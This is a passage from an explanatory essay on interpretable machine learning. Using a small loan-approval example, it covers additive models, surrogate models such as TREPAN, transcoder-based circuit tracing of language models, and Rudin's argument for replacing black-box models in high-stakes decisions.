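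In the loan example, suppose for simplicity that g leaves the repayment rate unchanged. The program starts by predicting the average rate, 0.45, for everyone. It corrects for income first. The repayment rate is 0.2 higher than predicted for people with a steady income and 0.2 lower for the others. The program corrects only a fraction of this gap, say a tenth, by adding 0.02 for a steady income and subtracting 0.02 otherwise. Then it recalculates the errors and does the same for debt, where the gap is 0.1 in each direction, and for credit history, where it is 0.05. When it returns to income, the gap is down to 0.18. After 50 rounds, less than 1% of each gap remains. The total corrections settle at 0.2 above or below the average for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.05 for credit history. Adding them to 0.45 gives the same predictions as 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.1C.

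The small steps matter when features overlap. If the lender also recorded years in the current job, a program that took full steps would give whichever of the two features it trained on first most of the credit for what they have in common. With a very low learning rate, the order of the features does not matter, according to *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced the EBM software. When training ends, the program combines all the trees for each feature into a single lookup table. It then makes a prediction by looking up one number per feature and adding them. The program also repeats the training on different subsamples and averages the curves, which makes them more stable, as Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) explain in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*.

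The effect of low debt depends on income. To capture effects like this, EBMs add a few terms that each take two features and can be viewed as heat maps. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the procedure in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The program first fits the curves, then ranks all pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors, and adds terms for the top few. For the loan data, the additive formula is 0.1 too low when income and debt are both favourable or both unfavourable, and 0.1 too high otherwise. The pair of income and debt accounts for all of this error and the other two pairs for none, so adding that one term recovers the original loan formula.

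On real data the choice of pairs is less clear. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the standard method, FAST, to choose eight interactions from 500 records and then from fewer. Even with 400 records, only 55% to 60% of the choices stayed the same. Their method first fits a large pretrained network to the data, then looks for interactions in the network. With 200 to 400 records, 75% to 88% of its choices stayed the same, but only 60% did with 100.

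### The refused applicant gets a loan

If the lender leaves out the pairwise term and uses the additive formula, the refused applicant scores 0.6 and gets the loan. Fitting the three terms on the log-odds scale, as EBM software would, also gives about 0.60, so the simplified arithmetic does not cause the reversal.

The sum explains the new decision exactly, because the new model uses that sum to decide, but it doesn't explain the old refusal. The applicant will probably welcome the change, but the lender may not. Half of the people with this record default. At the costs used to set the 0.55 threshold, the lender loses an average of 11% of what a repaid loan earns on each such loan, and its total profit falls by a twelfth.

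Three understandable models, each short enough to fit on one page, disagree about this applicant. The optimal rule list refuses the loan, the additive formula grants it, and the additive formula with one pairwise term refuses it. A lender that replaces its model should therefore check whose decisions change, as well as how much the average error grows.

### The pneumonia model

Reading an additive model helped researchers find a dangerous pattern in medical data. A large project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. Neural networks predicted most accurately. A less accurate program that learned readable rules found that asthma lowered the risk of death, the pattern that Lipton mentions.

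Caruana and colleagues explain that the aggressive treatment behind this pattern was intensive care, where hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma directly. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The project could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma feature. It rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and so looked low-risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change its sign.

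In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their additive model had 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. In the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team says it believes the old neural network had also learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed them because the rule program had found only the asthma pattern.

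The proposed repair is to delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not introduce an overall bias. But the data record what happens to people with asthma who get intensive care, so they can't show how high the redrawn curve should be. Caruana notes that it would be unethical to collect data on patients with asthma who don't get that care. Doctors therefore have to use their judgement to set the new value. The repair would not improve the model's score on the usual accuracy test, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care.

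### How far "interpretable" reaches

Caruana and colleagues call the 56-term model intelligible. *Methods Overview* distinguishes between interpreting a whole model, its parts, and its single predictions, and the 56-term model is more clearly interpretable in its parts than as a whole. A doctor can study any one of its 56 graphs, but few people could keep them all in mind at once and work out how they combine. Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is a very sparse linear regression or a very short tree, "if at all", and the one-rule loan list is short enough to qualify.

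The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, which could reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting such details as causal, because a curve can change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature and retrains the model.

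Parts of a rule list also depend on one another. Molnar's example of a model with readable parts is a huge decision list whose rules a reader can inspect one at a time. But the fortieth rule applies only to cases that the first thirty-nine didn't match, so a reader who skips those rules doesn't know which cases it covers. A curve in an additive model applies to every case, which makes it easier to read alone.

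In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted the fitted pieces an auditor would have to inspect in different models. Over 40 datasets, EBMs averaged 3,273 lookup-table cells, or 2,278 on the 24 real-world datasets. XGBoost, whose boosted-tree models are usually considered black boxes, averaged 1,708 leaves (the end points of its trees). RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules, averaged 131 terms, and Krishnamoorthy's own method averaged about 120.

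By this count, an EBM is larger than the black box it might replace. Krishnamoorthy cautions that the pieces are not equivalent, and the difference favours the EBM. In an EBM, hundreds of neighbouring cells form one curve a person can read at a glance, while a boosted-tree model scatters the effect of a single feature over many leaves. The count is a better measure of the work of checking every number than of how hard the model is to understand. Still, a curve with hundreds of steps may not be easily summed up in a statement a loan officer could repeat. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, make this complaint about flexible additive models and propose one that allows at most two cut-offs per numerical feature when classifying cases.

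People may be able to understand a larger model only one prediction at a time. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to go through, so they examined the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the four largest terms all counted hospital stays, including 19 in the past year.

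The researchers say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for one patient. All the terms together explain the prediction exactly, but a short list leaves out a great deal. For the patient at 93% risk, the six largest terms add about 1.5 to the log-odds. Going from the average risk of 9% to 93% requires an increase of about 5, so about 70% of the difference comes from smaller terms.

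## Imitating a black box with a simpler model

A lender can keep its black box and explain it to applicants with a global surrogate, a readable model fitted to imitate it. Building one requires little more than permission to run the black box on some inputs, because the surrogate is trained on the black box's outputs instead of recorded outcomes. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the steps for car insurance prices.

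The next step is to measure fidelity. For decisions, the engineer counts agreements. For scores, a common measure is R², the share of the variation in the black box's scores that the surrogate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

Here f is the black box, g is the surrogate, and m is the average of the black box's scores, which is 0.45 in the loan example. A surrogate that reproduces every score has an R² of 1.

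| Surrogate for the loan model | Decisions matched | R² | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone 0.45, and so refuse everyone | 6 of 8 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.1C | 7 of 8 | 0.84 | Approve |
| Steady income and low debt? If yes 0.85, if no 0.32 | 8 of 8 | 0.85 | Refuse |

The last row is a tree that gives each group its average score. It matches every decision but loses most of the detail in the scores. Everyone the lender turns down gets 0.32, although their real scores run from 0.2 to 0.5, so the refused applicant can't tell from the tree that they were only 0.05 short. The additive formula has almost the same R² but makes different errors, and it matches only one more decision than refusing everyone would.

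### TREPAN: growing a tree by asking questions

Programs that learn decision trees from data tend to run short of it. Each question divides the records into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom of a tree rest on very few cases. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem by imitating a neural network, which will classify as many invented cases as the program needs. Their program, TREPAN, works as follows:

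1. Run the network on the training records and replace the recorded outcomes with its answers.
2. Start with a tree that has one node and gives everyone the same answer. At each later stage, expand the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. Gather at least 1,000 inputs for that node. If there are too few training records, invent more by drawing each feature at random, as often as its values occur in the data, within the limits set by the questions higher up. Ask the network to classify them.
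4. Find the best question about a single feature, then try adding conditions to it. The result may be an "m-of-n" question, which asks whether at least m of n listed conditions hold.
5. Stop dividing a branch once the program is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer from the network.
6. Finish when no branch needs dividing or the tree has 15 questions.

In the loan example, every input reaches the first node and "refuse" is right for 75% of them, so the node's value is 1 × 0.25. Income and debt make equally good first questions. If the program picks income and then adds low debt, it gets the question "at least 2 of: steady income, low debt", which separates approvals from refusals perfectly, so the tree is finished.

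Inventing inputs also guards against a failure described earlier. In the lender's records, low debt and a long credit history always went together, so a rule based on income and history matched the model on every record. TREPAN draws debt and history separately, so at the first node about one invented applicant in eight would have the refused applicant's combination, and the rule would no longer look perfect. However, some invented applicants may be impossible in real life, and the program may use some of its questions to imitate the network on them.

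Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on real records they had held back from training. C4.5 is a standard program that learns trees directly from data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
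| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The imitations predicted real outcomes better than the trees learned from those outcomes, although for promoters the difference could have been due to chance. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155, though TREPAN's questions were longer, with 36 conditions in total.

On the promoter data, the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes, so someone who studied it to learn where the network fails would miss most of them. The network misclassified 9.4% of the DNA sequences, the tree misclassified 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Each sequence either is a promoter or is not, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Both therefore misclassified (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2, or about 3.8%, of the sequences, which is about 40% of the network's 9.4%. For the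 congressional votes, the same calculation shows that the tree repeated about 83% of the network's mistakes.

### When the imitation takes over

The Alan Turing Institute's list of *global surrogates* includes model distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to reproduce what a large one (the teacher) has learned. Engineers usually do this to reduce computing costs, and then use the student in place of the teacher. If the student is another neural network, it may take less computing power to run but be no easier to understand. If it is a short tree or formula, as in mimic learning, a lender can use it either to replace the teacher or to explain it.

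A teacher's scores can be better training material than the original records. A record shows only whether someone repaid or defaulted. The repayment rate among 100 borrowers like the refused applicant would typically be off by about 0.05, which is the distance between that applicant's score and the threshold. The loan model gives the score of 0.5 directly. However, a student also learns its teacher's errors.

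If the student is the additive formula, its score of 0.6 would approve the applicant whom the old model refused. That score explains a real approval if the formula makes the decision, but if the old model makes it, the approval never happened. The same function can therefore be a true or a false explanation, depending on which model decides.

The refused applicant would at least notice the contradiction, but someone with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history would not, because the formula and the model both refuse them. Under the formula, they score 0.5, and a long credit history would raise that to 0.6 and get them the loan. They could spend years building one, only to score 0.5 on the real model and be refused again. Their case still counts towards the formula's fidelity, because the two decisions match. Rudin objects to using imitations for important decisions partly because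 of errors like these.

### Replacing parts of a language model

Researchers imitate parts of a large language model because no short tree could imitate the whole model. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, transforms each token's numbers separately. The MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

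*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a surrogate for a single MLP. A transcoder receives the same input as the MLP and learns to predict its output, but it has many more units and only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features as well, although they are quantities inside the network and not facts about an applicant. They work out what a feature means mainly by looking at the texts that activate it. (Others train a language model with few connections and link it to an ordinary one, which is a form of steering.)

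At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the running list at layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) holds the activity of the features that read there. The function JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The matrices E and D, which training adjusts, govern what features read and write, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP's real output y(ℓ). Training minimises

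Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum is the error over all layers, and the second is a penalty over all features. For feature i, aᵢ is its activity, ‖Dᵢ‖ is the combined size of its output weights, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features. Training-time steering uses a similar objective, but here the penalty changes only the imitation, not the language model.

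The largest version for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active on average.

The full replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The mismatch is partly due to errors that build up across layers. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, and the transcoder never saw such inputs in training.

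Replacement has gone better with images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that image models kept their zero-shot performance (performance on tasks they weren't specifically trained for) when cross-layer transcoders replaced their MLPs. If someone deployed such a model, the transcoders' features would be part of the computation that produces its decisions, so it would matter much less whether they resembled the original MLPs.

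Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study one answer from a language model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, how it rescaled its activations, and the transcoder's error on each MLP output. They then hold the attention patterns and rescaling fixed and add the errors back. The replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

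This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the replacement works like the original. In the loan example, subtracting 0.1 from the additive formula makes its output for the refused applicant match the model's output of 0.5. But the corrected formula still gives low debt an effect of 0.2, compared with 0.4 in the model.

The researchers use the corrected version to draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features contribute to one another and to the final answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and combining these results gives 95. Graphs are usually far too big to read, so the researchers prune them, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

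The corrections are unexplained. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refused, almost every node at the scrambled words was a correction, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Fixing the attention also leaves part of the model's behavior unexplained. Asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking B as the correct answer, but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

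### Why 50% and 98% are not comparable

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which uses a separate transcoder for each layer to study how Qwen-3 language models store and look up facts about a user. The original and the replacement chose the same top token on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, depending on the size of the model, so they disagreed on two to four of the 150 prompts for each model.

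Mao and colleagues used much narrower prompts, with fixed templates for three tasks. In one task, the model had to name one of four operations: add, update, delete or none. With so few sensible answers, even a poor imitation can often agree with the original, much as the rule "refuse everyone" matches most loan decisions. The Anthropic test used varied text and removed the easiest cases by leaving out every token that the original had predicted with at least 80% confidence.

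The two tests also used different language models and possibly different kinds of replacement. Mao and colleagues include corrections when they build their circuits, but do not say whether they removed the corrections for this test. If the corrections were left in, agreement would be nearly automatic. Separate transcoders probably do not explain the higher figure, because they did worse than cross-layer transcoders in the Anthropic test.

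### How sparsity can reward the wrong circuit

The penalty can be lower for a wrong account of the model than for a right one. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it in the next. A transcoder that follows both steps needs an active feature in each layer, and both features are penalized. A single cross-layer feature can instead read the input and write both results. If the two results are equally large, their combined size is √2, or about 1.4, times that of one, while two features would incur twice the penalty of one. Because tanh levels off, the shortcut's penalty is lower still.

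*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The model takes four yes-or-no inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two differ. Its first layer compares each pair and its second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features never activated. It had learned a lookup table from inputs to answers. Separate transcoders for each layer did recover the second step.

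A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, so the problem could be milder in a real language model. But the researchers found one troubling case, in which the model Gemma 2 completed a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Judging by the cross-layer graph, the model seemed to have just memorised the text. The graph from separate transcoders also showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and when the researchers turned these down, the model predicted "selling" instead. This result favours the second graph's account, though nobody knows the true circuit.

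Separate transcoders can also misrepresent the model they imitate. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a model that only takes the absolute value of each number it receives. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that input alone. The original model has no such feature, but training favored one special feature over the three ordinary ones needed to handle the same input.

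Olah suggests also penalising differences in how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes in the input. Adding this penalty removed the spurious feature, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. A similar penalty would catch the loan formula's mistake about debt, because for anyone with a steady income, the formula responds only half as strongly to low debt as the model does.

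Another option is to use the MLP's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons at each token, around 50, and trained a linear map to adjust their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than a model built from transcoders did. However, the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, so some of what they reproduce must make little difference to the predictions.

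Many transcoder features were also close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies made up roughly half of the active features across 13 public transcoders. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes. Neurons therefore seem safer to use, since an imitation cannot have invented them, but they are worse at picking out specific ideas. For about three-quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. A neuron's weaker activations also mix several meanings.

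### Testing the account on the original model

Researchers can test a replacement model's account on the original model. They change the activity of a feature, insert the result into the original model, and see whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. The pattern didn't hold exactly when they suppressed the 9, which produced 91 instead of the expected 92.

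They also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the strengths of influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

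According to Neuronpedia, several other groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. This suggests that the engineering works, but groups that use the same kind of transcoder may share its biases, so interventions are stronger evidence.

The interventions so far are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features at once, and they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The graphs make much finer predictions than these interventions can test, down to the effect of a single feature at a single layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

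## The argument for replacing black boxes, premise by premise

Explaining a black box with a second model that imitates it leaves two models to check, and either may be faulty. Rudin argues that a single interpretable model should make high-stakes decisions instead. Her argument has four premises. First, an interpretable model need not be less accurate than a black box. Second, an explanation that is not the model itself must be wrong somewhere. Third, explanations that are wrong or have too little detail do harm. Fourth, people who look for an accurate interpretable model can usually find one.

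She draws two policy proposals from this. The stronger would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods.

### Accuracy need not be lost

Rudin makes this claim mainly about data whose features already mean something, such as a borrower's income. She writes that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists on such data once it is well prepared. In 2018 FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

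Her other reason is that people can improve their data when they can read the model. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. After reading the models, the team corrected errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and the predictions improved significantly. Benchmarks can't measure this kind of gain because they hold the dataset fixed. They can also leave a danger undetected, since repairing the asthma term in the pneumonia model would not have raised its test score.

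Benchmarks measure only how well each method predicts from the same records. Many report AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. Guessing gives 0.5. In the loan example, the original formula reaches 0.771 and the additive formula 0.765. The gap is small because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the two formulas rank the applicants almost identically. If the lender raised the threshold from 0.55 to 0.65, the additive formula would reproduce all eight decisions.

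Krishnamoorthy compared six methods on 40 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs had the best average rank, 2.75, just ahead of the boosted-tree programs LightGBM (2.80) and XGBoost (3.20). But 16 of the datasets were artificial, built to test how methods handle interactions between features. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM's average AUC was 0.909, and EBMs and XGBoost both reached 0.908. The shorter models, with 130 to 140 pieces to inspect, averaged about 0.90. So using a readable model lowered AUC by almost nothing if a model with thousands of table cells counts as readable, and by about 0.01 if it doesn't.

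Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They included no black boxes, so a lender can use their results to choose a replacement but not to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by switching. EBMs did best overall. For predicting quantities, the other methods fell into fairly clear tiers, and the researchers could often predict from a dataset's properties which of two methods would do better. For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, they found no stable order below EBMs, apart from one consistently weak method, and could not predict which of two methods would do better.

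A lender therefore has to try several methods, which can take a while. One program that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as an ordinary greedy program.

### A new kind of black box

Since Rudin wrote, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, mostly artificial ones. The lender gives the network its past borrowers' records and outcomes along with a new application, and the network predicts the new applicant's outcome without further training. This process produces no formula fitted to the lender's data that anyone could print out.

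*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 standings of TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets. TabArena rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system, which turns wins and losses into points. EBMs scored 1,254, LightGBM 1,411 and the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 1,859. By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat one on about 97%.

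Elo ignores the size of a win, but EBMs were also furthest behind on a measure that includes it. Their average gap to the best method on each dataset was 20.6%, compared with 17.1% for LightGBM and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. EBMs look weaker here than in Krishnamoorthy's comparison partly because TabArena includes 13 datasets that involve predicting a quantity, and LightGBM led EBMs by 365 Elo points on those.

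Loan data are a closer match for our lender. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan-default data. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, reached 0.750. The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the number of borrowers or the share who default:

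| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers per dataset | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Logistic regression performed about as well as boosted trees when there were few records or few defaults, but much worse when defaults were common. An EBM might close much of that gap because it can fit curves and interactions, but Baesens and colleagues did not test one.

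TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender that compared TabPFN-3's scores with a fixed threshold would lend too freely unless it corrected the scores first.

Tabular foundation models don't always outperform XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on four of eight medical datasets, by up to 0.033. But in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.026 higher than XGBoost on average across 49 classification datasets. A lender can no longer assume that an interpretable model will match the best black box, even on ordinary tables, although the difference may be small.

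Researchers can make these networks partly readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of one with a weighted average of past outcomes. If such a model gave the refused applicant 0.5, the lender could list the past borrowers behind that number and how much each one counted. On 55 datasets, the altered model performed on par with existing foundation models. But a large network still determines which borrowers are similar to the applicant, and the list doesn't explain why those borrowers count as similar.

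### Images and language

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would not be useful. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes a neural network with a prototype layer as the interpretable alternative. During training, the network picks out parts of training images to use as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by finding parts that resemble the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities.

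Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks their designers started from. The weighted sum is the actual computation, so it doesn't need to be approximated. But opaque layers still determine what counts as a resemblance, as with the list of past borrowers.

The premise is weakest for language. Rudin gives examples of logical rules, scoring systems and image classifiers, but offers no interpretable model that can write text or answer questions. The closest attempts, such as Anthropic's transcoders, replace parts of an existing language model. The full replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

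### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So if people still need the original, the explanation must misrepresent it somewhere. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people can't trust an explanation if they can't tell whether it is correct.

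This is right about a global surrogate that is supposed to give every score, because two functions that are not identical have different outputs for at least one input. But an explanation can claim less. In the loan example, "Nobody with high debt gets a loan" is true of all four kinds of applicant with high debt, and it accounts for the refusal. It omits the scores and does not cover people with low debt, so it is incomplete but not false.

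Rudin gives a similar example. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to hear only about it, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in their record.

She could reply that we trust such a statement only because we can read the model and check it. In the loan example, checking the statement about high debt takes four calculations. A black box with 130 yes-or-no features has far too many possible inputs to try them all. The stronger objection, then, is that partial explanations can be true but are often hard to verify.

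The 90% figure also draws attention to disagreements between the surrogate and the model, which a lender can see because it has both outputs for every applicant. It is much harder to notice when the two agree for different reasons, as with the applicant who could build up a long credit history in vain.

Rudin would rather call imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations. Those names suit many imitations, and anyone who uses them concedes that a description can be accurate without being the whole model.

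### COMPAS and the harm from bad explanations

Rudin's main example of a misleading explanation comes from ProPublica, whose journalists used a linear model to conclude that COMPAS depended on race. She points out that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, which makes a linear approximation especially risky.

A coefficient in a model that imitates another is weak evidence of what the original model uses. Suppose the original gives a score of 1 to people aged 20 and 0 to people aged 30 or 40, with equal numbers of each age. The best straight line gives these ages about 0.83, 0.33 and −0.17, so it is too low at 20 and 40 and too high at 30. If some ethnic group makes up a smaller share of the 30-year-olds than of the other two ages, a linear model can reduce its errors by adding points for membership of that group, even though the original score uses only age.

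Rudin presents a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

The number of factors matters because people have to type them in. If each entry has a 1% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin writes that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. Judges can also misapply a score when they can't see how it was calculated. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must consider it separately,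 and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

Bad explanations did not cause most of these problems. The length of the form causes the typing errors, and secrecy causes the judges' confusion. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if they were allowed to see it. If so, publishing the formula would make an imitation unnecessary, and the model would not have to be replaced. The misleading account also came from outsiders who had no access to the formula, so it is weak evidence about lenders who explain their own models.

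Rudin uses a heat map of the pixels a network relied on as an example of an explanation that gives too little information. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so neither can explain why the network labeled the photograph a husky. Someone who saw only the husky map might well find it convincing.

But explanations can also prevent harm. Rudin describes a network that relied partly on the word "portable" when analysing X-ray images, though the word refers to the equipment, not the patient's condition. She says an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the problem.

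### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields because of what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(h) is the error of model h, h* is the best model and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate, the set is

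{h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

With a finite dataset, it is often impossible to tell which of many different models is best. Rudin reasons that if the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, is large and varied, it probably contains functions that simpler ones can approximate well, and so probably some simple ones too. She suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

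The loan example is small enough to list the whole set. Each of the eight combinations can lead to approval or refusal, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible decision rules. Count it as an error to approve someone who defaults or refuse someone who would repay. The lowest possible error is then 27.5%. If the lender tolerates another 2.5 percentage points, four rules qualify:

| Who gets a loan | Error | Refused applicant | What would reverse the refusal |
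|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and low debt | 27.5% | Refused | Low debt |
| Steady income, plus low debt or a long credit history | 27.5% | Approved | |
| Steady income, plus low debt or a short credit history | 30% | Refused | Low debt or a shorter history |
| Steady income | 30% | Approved | |

The set does contain a very simple rule, which uses only income. It also contains an absurd one that penalises a long credit history. Two rules approve the applicant, and the other two refuse for different reasons. Whichever rule the lender adopts, it can give the applicant a true account of the decision. But it could have adopted another rule with little or no loss of accuracy and given a different, equally true account.

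Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. A loan officer, for example, would presumably reject the rule that penalises long histories. She acknowledges that some researchers disagree. The drawback for applicants is that a small change in the data can lead to a different model when the lender retrains, so someone who acts on the reason given this year may be given a different one next year.

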